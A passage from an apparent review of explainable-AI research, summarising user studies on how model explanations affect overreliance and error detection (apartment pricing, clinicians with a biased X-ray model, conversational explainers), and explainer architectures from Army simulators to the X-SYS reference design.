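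Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price. The first ten of these 12 had ordinary layouts. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many people could live there.

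| Test apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Two-feature prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary one | 1 | 1 | 925 | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| The 11th | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| The 12th | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none (invented) |

On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature calculation predicted the model's output best, while people who saw the eight-feature calculation did worse than those who saw no calculation.

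Better simulatability did not lead to better use of the model. People who saw the two-feature calculation said they were slightly more confident in the model's predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. All four groups with a model made better estimates than the group without one, though on average they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

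On the 12th apartment, people who saw a calculation corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. Based on the variances in the paper, the average gap works out to roughly $37,000, which is small compared with the predicted price of $1.5 million. On the 11th apartment, seeing the calculation did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction, but an unplanned analysis found that it made their estimates of the sale price worse. The people with no model did best on this apartment.

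The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results from its 750 participants were much the same.

Participants could have spotted the error from the calculation. At $350,000 per bathroom, the model will clearly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the researchers used this reasoning to design their test cases. But they had time and a reason to look for a weakness, while participants had the same numbers and were asked to price an apartment.

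### Why the calculation made mistakes harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes. One was information overload, because people busy with the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. Each participant's guess about the model's output stayed on the screen while she estimated the price. Someone who knew the formula would correctly guess about $1.5 million for the 12th apartment and then have that figure in front of her. People who could not see the calculation apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor.

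The last two experiments changed these conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the calculation make mistakes harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, on the 12th apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes, on the 12th apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No difference found |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's output | Yes, on both unusual apartments |
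| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the unusual layout | No difference found |

In the third experiment, participants assessed each apartment before they saw the model's prediction, and their own estimate stayed visible when the prediction appeared. Either change could explain why the harm disappeared.

The researchers had first planned to ask for an estimate just before showing each prediction, but in a pilot for that experiment, people who had seen the two-feature calculation gave estimates that were already close to the model's prediction, probably because they had begun to price apartments with the formula themselves. A good explanation can therefore make a user worse at checking the model, because her judgment is no longer independent of it.

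The fourth experiment tested the overload account directly. It dropped the guessing step, which removed the anchor. People who saw the calculation still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring can't be the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a red message beside the two unusual apartments, with an instruction to take the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the calculation no longer made a significant difference.

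This is reasonable evidence that the problem was one of attention, but it is weaker than it looks. The planned tests compared people with and without the calculation separately in each half of the experiment, and did not test whether the warning had narrowed the gap between them. On one of the two apartments, the difference was still in the same direction. The warning also told people what to do about the layout, rather than only pointing it out.

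"Distraction" may describe the problem better than "overload". The two-feature formula requires only two multiplications and a subtraction, but it draws attention to bathrooms and floor space, and the clue was in the number of bedrooms, which the formula leaves out. If the quantity of numbers were to blame, the eight-feature formula should have hidden mistakes much more than the two-feature one, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on people's ability to correct mistakes.

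Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, having users make their own prediction first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The last idea resembles the orange circles in SHAPRap. In their experiment, however, the researchers placed the message flagging unusual cases by hand, and only on the two apartments they had designed to fool the model. A real detector would miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

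### Counterfactuals that give a range

In a newer experiment on house prices, reported in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared two forms of a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual. A *point* counterfactual gives one set of changes that would alter the prediction. It might tell the user that the model would have predicted 50,000 less if the house had 105 square meters of living space instead of 120. An *interval-based* counterfactual gives a range of values that would have this effect, such as 95 to 110 square meters. The researchers hoped that a range would give users a broader picture of the model's behavior.

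In the experiment, 236 people were randomly assigned to see interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation. The task model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It accounted for 77% of the variation in the prices of houses outside its training data.

In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and their group's explanation, if any, and estimated the true price. Of the three explanation groups, only the interval group made estimates that were significantly closer to the true price than those of the group with no explanation. The differences between the three explanation types were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking, although the paper's abstract calls interval explanations clearly superior to the other types.

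Röber and colleagues treat the accuracy of these estimates as a measure of understanding. The measure is indirect, since a person could improve just by relying more on a fairly good prediction. The second part tested simulatability directly by showing participants 20 new houses without the predictions and asking them to guess what the model would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference.

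In the third part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether the model's estimate or their own should count. When they could see all ten features of a house, people in the interval group chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. When the researchers hid three of the features, every group mostly chose the model, and the groups no longer differed.

Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so the extra reliance on the model was probably justified on average. But they chose whether to rely on it before seeing any prediction or explanation for that house, so the choice shows a general willingness to trust the model, not an ability to reject a bad output. The researchers also kept the model's accuracy constant, and they say that testing whether trust is warranted would require varying it.

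### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan varied the quality of the model in an experiment with hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. Each assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

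The clinicians assessed two cases without AI to establish their baseline accuracy, then six with a model's predictions. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that a standard model made the predictions for three of the six cases and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, a saliency map laid over the X-ray. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

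Baseline accuracy was 73%. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for the cases with AI:

| Model | Accuracy without saliency maps | Accuracy with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Healthcare Dive reports that adding explanations raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Without explanations, most of the drop came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and The Hospitalist reports that the explanation maps did little to prevent these errors.

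The maps recovered two points of accuracy, a small share of what they could have. A clinician who recognized that the model was biased could have ignored it and relied on the rest of the record, which should have brought her accuracy back to about 73%.

### Whether the saliency maps carried a warning

The maps contained a sign of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that the team trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its saliency map marked bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. A map from the standard model marked an area inside the lungs of a patient who did have pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased maps to be obvious and had expected clinicians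 to stop relying on the predictions.

However, the sign was about the model's reasons, not whether a particular answer was correct. Some people over 80 do have pneumonia, so a clinician who disregarded the prediction would still need the symptoms and laboratory results to reach a diagnosis.

The diagnoses alone can't show why the warning failed. Clinicians may have barely looked at the map, taken the colors to mark where the disease was, or noticed the bones and trusted the prediction anyway. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. AuntMinnie reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many had no particular reason to read a strange map as a warning. They also couldn't ask what the colors meant, as they could have with a conversational interface.

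The researchers assigned the maps at random, so the experiment is good evidence that adding these maps to these predictions did not restore accuracy. It didn't test whether a better display of the same evidence would have helped. For example, an interface could have added the sentence "This score depends mainly on bones outside the lungs", much as the red message in the apartment experiment pointed out the unusual layout. The apartment result suggests that such a message would be worth testing.

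The result is a problem for the US Food and Drug Administration, which, according to the University of Michigan, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Such review protects patients only if clinicians can spot faulty logic. In an editorial that accompanied the experiment, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his coauthors argued that the time pressure of real clinical work would probably make such errors worse. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved, called for research on how to train clinicians to recognize AI's limitations. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, so the size of the effect in a hospital remains uncertain.

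### Other clinical studies

In other medical experiments, a model's predictions helped clinicians more than its explanations did. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also had saliency maps, but this further gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average accuracy went from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI predictions, and adding explanations did not improve it significantly.

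These averages may not show what happens when the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so it could not measure overreliance.

Wrong advice can make even specialists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

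### Withholding a prediction instead of explaining it

If clinicians can't recognize a wrong prediction, a designer could try hiding it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

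The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and included some correct ones so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so a hospital could not expect to have a filter nearly as reliable.

The results below cover only the predictions that the filter picked out, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

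| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments that they missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

(The intervals overlap so much partly because the patients differed greatly. The researchers' significance tests allowed for those differences.)

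Nearly all of these predictions were wrong, so the 50% in the middle column is close to the rate at which clinicians overrode the model. Clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time when they saw no prediction, and showing them the wrong answer significantly reduced their accuracy, so the 50% shouldn't be read as the share of the model's errors they caught.

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the baseline, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a needed treatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were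 also older and included more physicians.

A blank space on the screen thus seems to have influenced clinicians as well. They may have taken it to mean that the model had found nothing, or they may have thought more readily of the conditions that did have a score. The researchers had tried to prevent the first of these by requiring everyone in this group, before the AI cases began, to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could have gone either way and that they should make their own assessment.

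## Conversation as the interface to a separate explanation module

A conversational interface lets users ask questions about an explanation, which the clinicians with the X-ray maps couldn't do. In one common design, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) converses with the user while a separate program computes the explanation. Unlike MYCIN's explainer, which relied on fixed sentence patterns, a language model accepts almost any wording. Because the separate program supplies the content of the explanation, the language model doesn't have to invent it, as it might when explaining its own answers.

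### Turning a question into a query

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system of this kind. The system answers questions about any model that classifies the rows of a table, such as one that predicts diabetes from patients' records. A user can ask, for example, how important body mass index is for the predictions about people over 30.

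1. A language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language: select the patients over 30, then find BMI's rank among the features.
2. An execution engine runs the query on the task model and its data. If the query calls for an explanation, the engine tries several methods and keeps the one that matches the model's behavior best.
3. The system puts the result into a reply. In the published example, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, where 1 is the most important.

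In the same example, the user then asks which patients the model typically gets wrong. The reply describes several groups, including a group of 53 patients for whom the model is wrong 62.3% of the time. This directly answers "When do you fail?", one of the questions on Gunning's list for DARPA.

Translating questions into queries was the weak point. The best version produced exactly the right query for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the data set, but for only 24% to 51% of questions that required a kind of query it had not seen in training. The system only allows queries it can run, so when it mistranslates a question, the user may still get a fluent and accurate answer to a different question.

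Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. Health workers and graduate students in machine learning answered five multiple-choice questions with each. More than 80% of each group found TalkToModel easier, and 73% of the health workers and 54% of the students said they would be more likely to use it. The questions covered facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, and did not require participants to decide whether a prediction was right.

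### A planner that explains conflicts between goals

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, applied the design to planning. Their task model is a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that will achieve a set of goals. Often there isn't time for every goal, and the user has to choose which ones to give up. A separate explanation program calculates two things that can help her:

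- a *conflict* is a set of goals that she can't achieve together, although she could achieve them if she left out any one of them;
- a *correction* is a set of goals that she could drop to make all the others achievable, with no goal dropped unnecessarily.

For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form a conflict. The two corrections are to drop dinner or to drop the match.

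Every correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also clashed with the match, the parent could resolve both conflicts by dropping the match, or by keeping it and dropping both shopping and dinner. The main task in the user study had only 19 goals, but these produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, too many for a participant to simply read through.

Three translators connect the user to these calculations. Each is a function that turns one kind of input into one kind of output.

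| Translator | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal translator | A wish in ordinary language | A logical formula that the planner can check, or nothing if no formula fits | "Never bring kids shopping" becomes "at no time is a kid at the store" in logical notation |
| Question translator | A question in ordinary language | A question type and the goals it concerns, or nothing if no type fits | "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes *can*, {shopping} |
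| Explanation translator | A set of formal explanations | A reply in ordinary language | {match} becomes "You'd need to cancel the sports match" |

All three use the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with different instructions. Another component suggests up to three questions at each step, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any.

Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

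1. The question translator turns this into the type *how* and the goal {dinner}. The screen shows the parent how the system has understood her question.
2. The explanation program looks for corrections that don't give up dinner, and finds {match}. It would also remove from the correction any goals that the current plan already fails to achieve, since dropping them would cost her nothing.
3. The explanation translator tells her that she would need to cancel the match.

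The calculation in the middle is exact only for the planning problem as someone has described it. If the description omits a neighbor who could drive the children, the program will report a conflict that doesn't exist.

Errors can also occur before or after the calculation. If the question translator misclassified a *how* question as a *can* question, the parent would learn only that dinner is impossible, because the program answers *can* questions on the assumption that she will keep everything already in the plan. The goal translator might write a formula that doesn't match what she said. When there are many corrections, the explanation translator has to select or summarize, and it could leave out the one she would have preferred. The system also sends some follow-up questions to the explanation translator without a new calculation, so the reply depends on how well the language model interprets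 the earlier results.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from the user study and found that the question translator had correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. Most of the failures were routing errors, such as treating a question that needed a new calculation as a follow-up. This result covers only the question translator, because they did not measure the accuracy of the explanation translator and switched off the goal translator so that all participants would work on the same problem.

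In the study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. The system had no access to the points, so it couldn't recommend the best combination. One group chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from templates, while the other used the chat.

| Average result | Fixed questions and templates | Chat |
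|---|---|---|
| Points (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Time spent (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |

Chat users rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. Because one message could ask about many goals at once, their average of 11.4 questions produced the equivalent of 41.7 queries to the explanation program. The difference in points was not statistically significant. The paper claims evidence of better performance with the chat, based on a trend toward higher scores after the same number of planning steps, but the trend disappears when scores are compared by time spent.

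In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the other group showed no such relationship. The questions may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

Both groups used the same planner and explanation program, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the interface. It provides little evidence about free conversation, because chat users picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions. It also doesn't test whether conversation helps people catch errors, since the participants received no wrong recommendations.

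### Leaky explanations

Even a correct answer can lead a user to a false conclusion. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls an explanation *leaky* if it hides details that people need to judge what they can conclude from it. When people want to know something the explanation doesn't cover, they often fill the gap with their own assumptions about how it works.

The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The task model was a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, with 50 as the pass mark. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

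- a bar chart of the SHAP contributions to his score;
- a counterfactual with the smallest changes that would get him approved;
- a set of curves, one for each factor, which showed how his score would change if that factor changed and the others stayed the same. (The technical name is individual conditional expectation, or ICE.)

For each explanation, participants answered four questions, including which factors had affected the score most and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four, but participants rarely recognized this. One participant saw three negative bars and concluded that Alex needed to increase those values. That would be bad advice if one of the bars showed the share of available credit he had already used, and was negative because he had used too much.

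The curves also misled people about what had affected Alex's score. One participant thought that his on-time payment rate had affected it most because it "has the steepest curve". But the curve shows how his score would change if the rate changed, whereas the SHAP chart compares Alex's actual details with those of an average applicant. If he pays on time about as often as the average applicant, his payment rate will explain almost none of the difference between his score and the average score, however steep the curve is.

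Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants who saw all three explanations on a dashboard tended to rely on a favorite and treat the others as confirmation, or ignore them if they seemed to conflict with it. An ordinary chatbot that found the right explanation for each question didn't solve the problem either. It never told people why the explanation they had started with couldn't answer their question, so they often went on misreading it.

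The Explanation Navigator adds that correction. Its knowledge base, written by the researchers, records what each explanation method is for, how it works and what people can't conclude from it. For example, a user looking at the curves might ask which factor affected Alex's score most.

1. A language model, GPT-5.1, works out that she wants to know the importance of each factor for this score.
2. It compares her question with the knowledge base's entry for the curves and finds a mismatch.
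3. The reply tells her that each curve changes one factor while keeping the others fixed, so the curves can't rank the factors.
4. Ordinary code computes the SHAP chart, and the reply presents it with the reason why it suits her question. The curves stay on the screen.

When the researchers checked 100 queries, they found that the language model had chosen the right tool for 83 of them.

Xuan and colleagues then tested the system online with 316 people in six groups. Three groups saw the bar chart and the other three saw the curves. For each type of explanation, one group had no chatbot, one had a chatbot that explained the limits but did not offer another explanation, and one had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

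Everyone then took a quiz, without the chatbot, about two new applicants. The researchers designed it this way to test whether people had learned to read the explanation, rather than whether they could look up the answers. The correct response to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Average quiz result | No chatbot | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
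| Bar chart: unanswerable questions recognized | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: unanswerable questions recognized | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Bar chart: answerable questions answered correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Most questions had three or four options, so people without a chatbot recognized the unanswerable ones no more often than if they had guessed. Explaining the limits helped, and offering a suitable alternative as well helped significantly more. People had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions. With the full Navigator, those scores rose by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. (The paper's overall scores for the bar chart don't all agree with the separate scores in the table, so the exact figures need some caution.)

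Part of the improvement may have come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. They also had instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, with suggested questions much like those in the quiz. The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that ordinary conversation is not enough comes from the nine interviews.

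The quiz tested whether participants understood the limits of an explanation. They never had to accept or reject one of the model's predictions, so the study doesn't show whether that understanding helps people rely on the model more appropriately.

### Conversation compared with a dashboard

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, did measure reliance. Their 306 participants decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. The model was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the other four could also consult five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through different interfaces:

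- a dashboard with a tab for each method;
- a chatbot with prepared questions, which users selected with buttons and menus;
- a similar chatbot that also prompted users to check the three features they had relied on most in their first decision;
- a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which users could ask anything in their own words.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Chatbot with prompts | GPT-4 chatbot |
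|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Time spent (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The fourth row is a version of the override rate that covers only cases where the user started with the right answer. All four explanation interfaces made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and the GPT-4 chatbot had a significantly stronger effect than the dashboard. Only the button chatbot made people significantly more likely to accept a correction from the model. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and on average every group was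 less accurate than it would have been by copying the model.

The model was right 70% of the time, so each person saw only about three wrong predictions, which makes the individual rates rough. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group in a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. The increase in overreliance across all four interfaces is therefore better established than the particular harm from GPT-4.

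In the paper's statistical tests, trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots, and no chatbot significantly improved understanding. These results don't support the abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it than the dashboard did. However, users of the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots found the system more understandable and predictable than people who saw no explanations did.

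The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations on the only objective measure of understanding, which compared the features people said had driven their decisions with the features SHAP ranked highest for the model. The test is imperfect because a user with good reasons of her own would score low. But the GPT-4 group agreed with the model 89% of the time, so many of its members seem to have accepted the model's answers without taking in which features drove them.

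### Why fluent answers may persuade without informing

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants who reported better understanding and more trust also tended to over-rely more on the model. This fits the suggestion, but the researchers did not measure the illusion directly.

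The form of an explanation may contribute too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 participants in their analysis made a first choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw which features mattered most, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

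When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, a written explanation raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer by a factor of 6.5 compared with no explanation. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the explanation switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

People also did not always read the explanations closely. In one case, Spillner and colleagues gave people an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the other answer, and 87% of those people missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

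This evidence has limits. The text was not part of a conversation, and the bar chart was also persuasive, raising the odds of switching by a factor of 4.9. The researchers ran the analysis after their original plan failed. They also replaced the AI system between the study's two rounds, so people who saw text or a bar chart received advice from a different system than people who saw highlighting or no explanation.

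Conversation may also fail to improve judgment for a simpler reason. The methods behind the loan chatbots could show why the model had made a prediction or what would change it, but not how often the model was wrong about similar applicants. Asking more questions may therefore only have given users more reasons to agree with the model.

TalkToModel's query about the model's mistakes could supply the missing information, but a user would have to think to ask. Suggested questions might help, since chat users in the planning study took most of their questions from the suggestions. For example, a loan chatbot could offer "How often is the model wrong about applicants like this one?" beside every prediction. None of these experiments tested whether people would then keep more of their own correct answers.

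## Software architectures that keep module and interface apart

A chat window can answer a question only if another program has the necessary data. Designers of military training simulators ran into this limit in the early 2000s, when they tried to let officers question computer-controlled soldiers.

One of these simulators was Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army captains described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town, then goes back over the mission in an after-action review, the Army exercise that the Oregon State team later adapted. The soldiers' behavior had become complex enough to cause a problem for training, because players might feel that their orders had no effect or blame the AI for their own mistakes.

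When a player orders a platoon to clear a building, the task model splits the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then splits the assault by floor and room. A logging program records every shot and every change to a unit or task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. In the review, the player clicks on a soldier and chooses from five questions about his platoon, which cover its task, the task's status, its organization, its number of soldiers and its remaining ammunition. The explainer looks up the answer in the log and fills in a sentence template.

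The system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" because the task model contained the order of the steps but no reason for it. Similarly, MYCIN's tetracycline rule contained an age limit but no medical reason for it.

Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams, the smaller groups within a platoon. The designers removed these questions, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers revealed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. Removing them may have made sense for trainees, but anyone judging the AI would have wanted to see those answers. In a 2003 evaluation by the Army Research Institute, 60% of the soldiers said the game had high training value. The published results did not mention the explanations.

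### One explainer for several simulators

Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, objected that explainers like this one were "tied to a particular AI system". Debrief, a 1994 program that explained simulated pilots by rerunning them with parts of their memory changed, had the same limitation because it relied on special features of Soar, the software that controlled the pilots. Core and colleagues also credit the team of van Lent, one of their coauthors, with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

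They couldn't follow Swartout, who had a program write the expert system and record the reasons along the way, because other people had already built the simulators. Instead, they designed a separate explainer that could connect to different simulators. It had these parts:

- an import program, which translates the simulator's behaviors and logs into a common database;
- a reasoner, which turns each question into a database query;
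- a language generator, which puts the result into English using templates;
- a dialogue manager, which coordinates the other parts and keeps track of which questions are available;
- a user interface, which displays menus and answers.

The interface exchanges text messages with the rest of the explainer. A message might contain the items on a menu or the user's choice, but it doesn't specify how the menu should look, so a designer can use buttons or a drop-down list without changing the explanation module.

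The connection to the simulator was much harder to standardize. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues list three kinds of information the explainer needed: definitions of everything the soldiers could do, a description of the scenario (including the soldiers' equipment, orders and rules for opening fire), and regular records of what was happening. The group connected the explainer to Full Spectrum Command and to an early version of another Army simulator, the OneSAF Objective System, and found gaps in both.

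| Missing from the simulator's records | Simulator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' positions between events | Full Spectrum Command | The explainer usually couldn't locate a soldier unless he had just fired or started a new task |
| Whether soldiers were standing, kneeling or lying down | Full Spectrum Command | It couldn't answer questions about posture |
| The larger task a unit was carrying out | OneSAF | The researchers entered the mission phases by hand, which gave wrong answers if a unit had to abandon the plan |
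| Who had which role, such as throwing the grenade | OneSAF | The researchers watched a run and entered the roles by hand |
| The goals behind actions | Both | It couldn't answer any "why" questions |

Even a complete record could be misleading. In one log from Full Spectrum Command, the program created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds. The updates only filled in details, but an explainer that treated each update as a new decision would have reported that the soldier kept changing his mind.

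Gomboc and colleagues give the example of a fire team that suppresses enemy fire by throwing a grenade into a room before entering. OneSAF represented the grenade only as a step in a procedure, so the explainer could list the steps but couldn't explain the grenade's purpose or suggest another way to achieve it.

Missing reasons also make it harder to anticipate failures. Suppose a simulated rifleman never checks whether his orders allow him to fire. As Core and colleagues point out, an observer might have to watch many runs before seeing him fire when forbidden. Asking about a single shot, even a permitted one, would show sooner whether the check was part of his reasoning, so the observer could predict the failure before it happened. But in the version of OneSAF that the group had used, a separate piece of code fired the weapons automatically, and the explainer had no access to the reasons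 for firing.

How much work a new connection took depended on how the simulator represented behavior:

| Representation of behavior | How the explainer gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with explicit goals, conditions and effects | Automatic import | Few simulators have them |
| Rules | Import after someone has marked which conditions are real reasons and which are bookkeeping | Programmers may change a rule and forget to update the marks |
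| Fixed procedures | An expert writes a separate description by hand | Every change to the simulator requires the same change in the description |

An explainer that relies on a hand-written description of the system can keep giving fluent but outdated answers after programmers change the system's behavior. MYCIN's explainer had the same weakness.

The group's next simulator, Virtual Humans, did contain some of the reasons for its characters' behavior. A student plays an army captain who has to persuade a doctor to move his clinic. In the example from Core and colleagues, the captain admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor ends the conversation. In the review, the student asks the simulated doctor why the negotiation failed and learns that the doctor no longer trusted the captain. The student then asks a further question and learns that the captain had committed himself to something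 the doctor did not want. The explainer could give these answers because the simulator's rules tied trust to shared goals, credibility and familiarity, and its log recorded when trust fell.

Connecting this one simulator still took a lot of work. The team wrote 110 questions, extended the language templates and built another screen. Of the several hundred rules, the team covered only those about trust, and linked them by hand to English phrases. Importing the doctor's model of physical actions also unexpectedly exposed bugs in that model. Core and colleagues planned to evaluate the system with the Army, but they report no test with students.

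### X-SYS and its five components

In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) take up the same problem for machine learning. They cite the 2006 system as an early example of separating the parts, but consider it dated. They propose a *reference architecture*, a general blueprint that developers can adapt. They argue that researchers have plenty of explanation methods but little guidance on building them into software that people use every day. For example, a practitioner debugging a medical model may wait too long for each explanation, or may find a bad one and be unable to tell which version of the model produced it.

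X-SYS divides an explainable system into five components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| XUI Services (XUI stands for explanation user interface) | Displays explanations, keeps track of what the user is doing and turns her actions into requests |
| Explanation Services | Computes explanations and can alter the model's internal signals to test their effect |
| Model Services | Runs the task model and gives access to its internal values and version number |
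| Data Services | Stores inputs, reference data, past explanations and records of use |
| Orchestration and Governance | Passes requests between the other components, reuses saved results, controls access and keeps audit logs |

The first three rows correspond to the explanation interface, the explanation module and the task model. The other two cover work that is easy to overlook in a laboratory demonstration. For instance, a bank may need to show an auditor the explanation a loan officer saw six months ago, even though it has since replaced the model.

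Labarta and colleagues chose the components to support four qualities, which they abbreviate as STAR:

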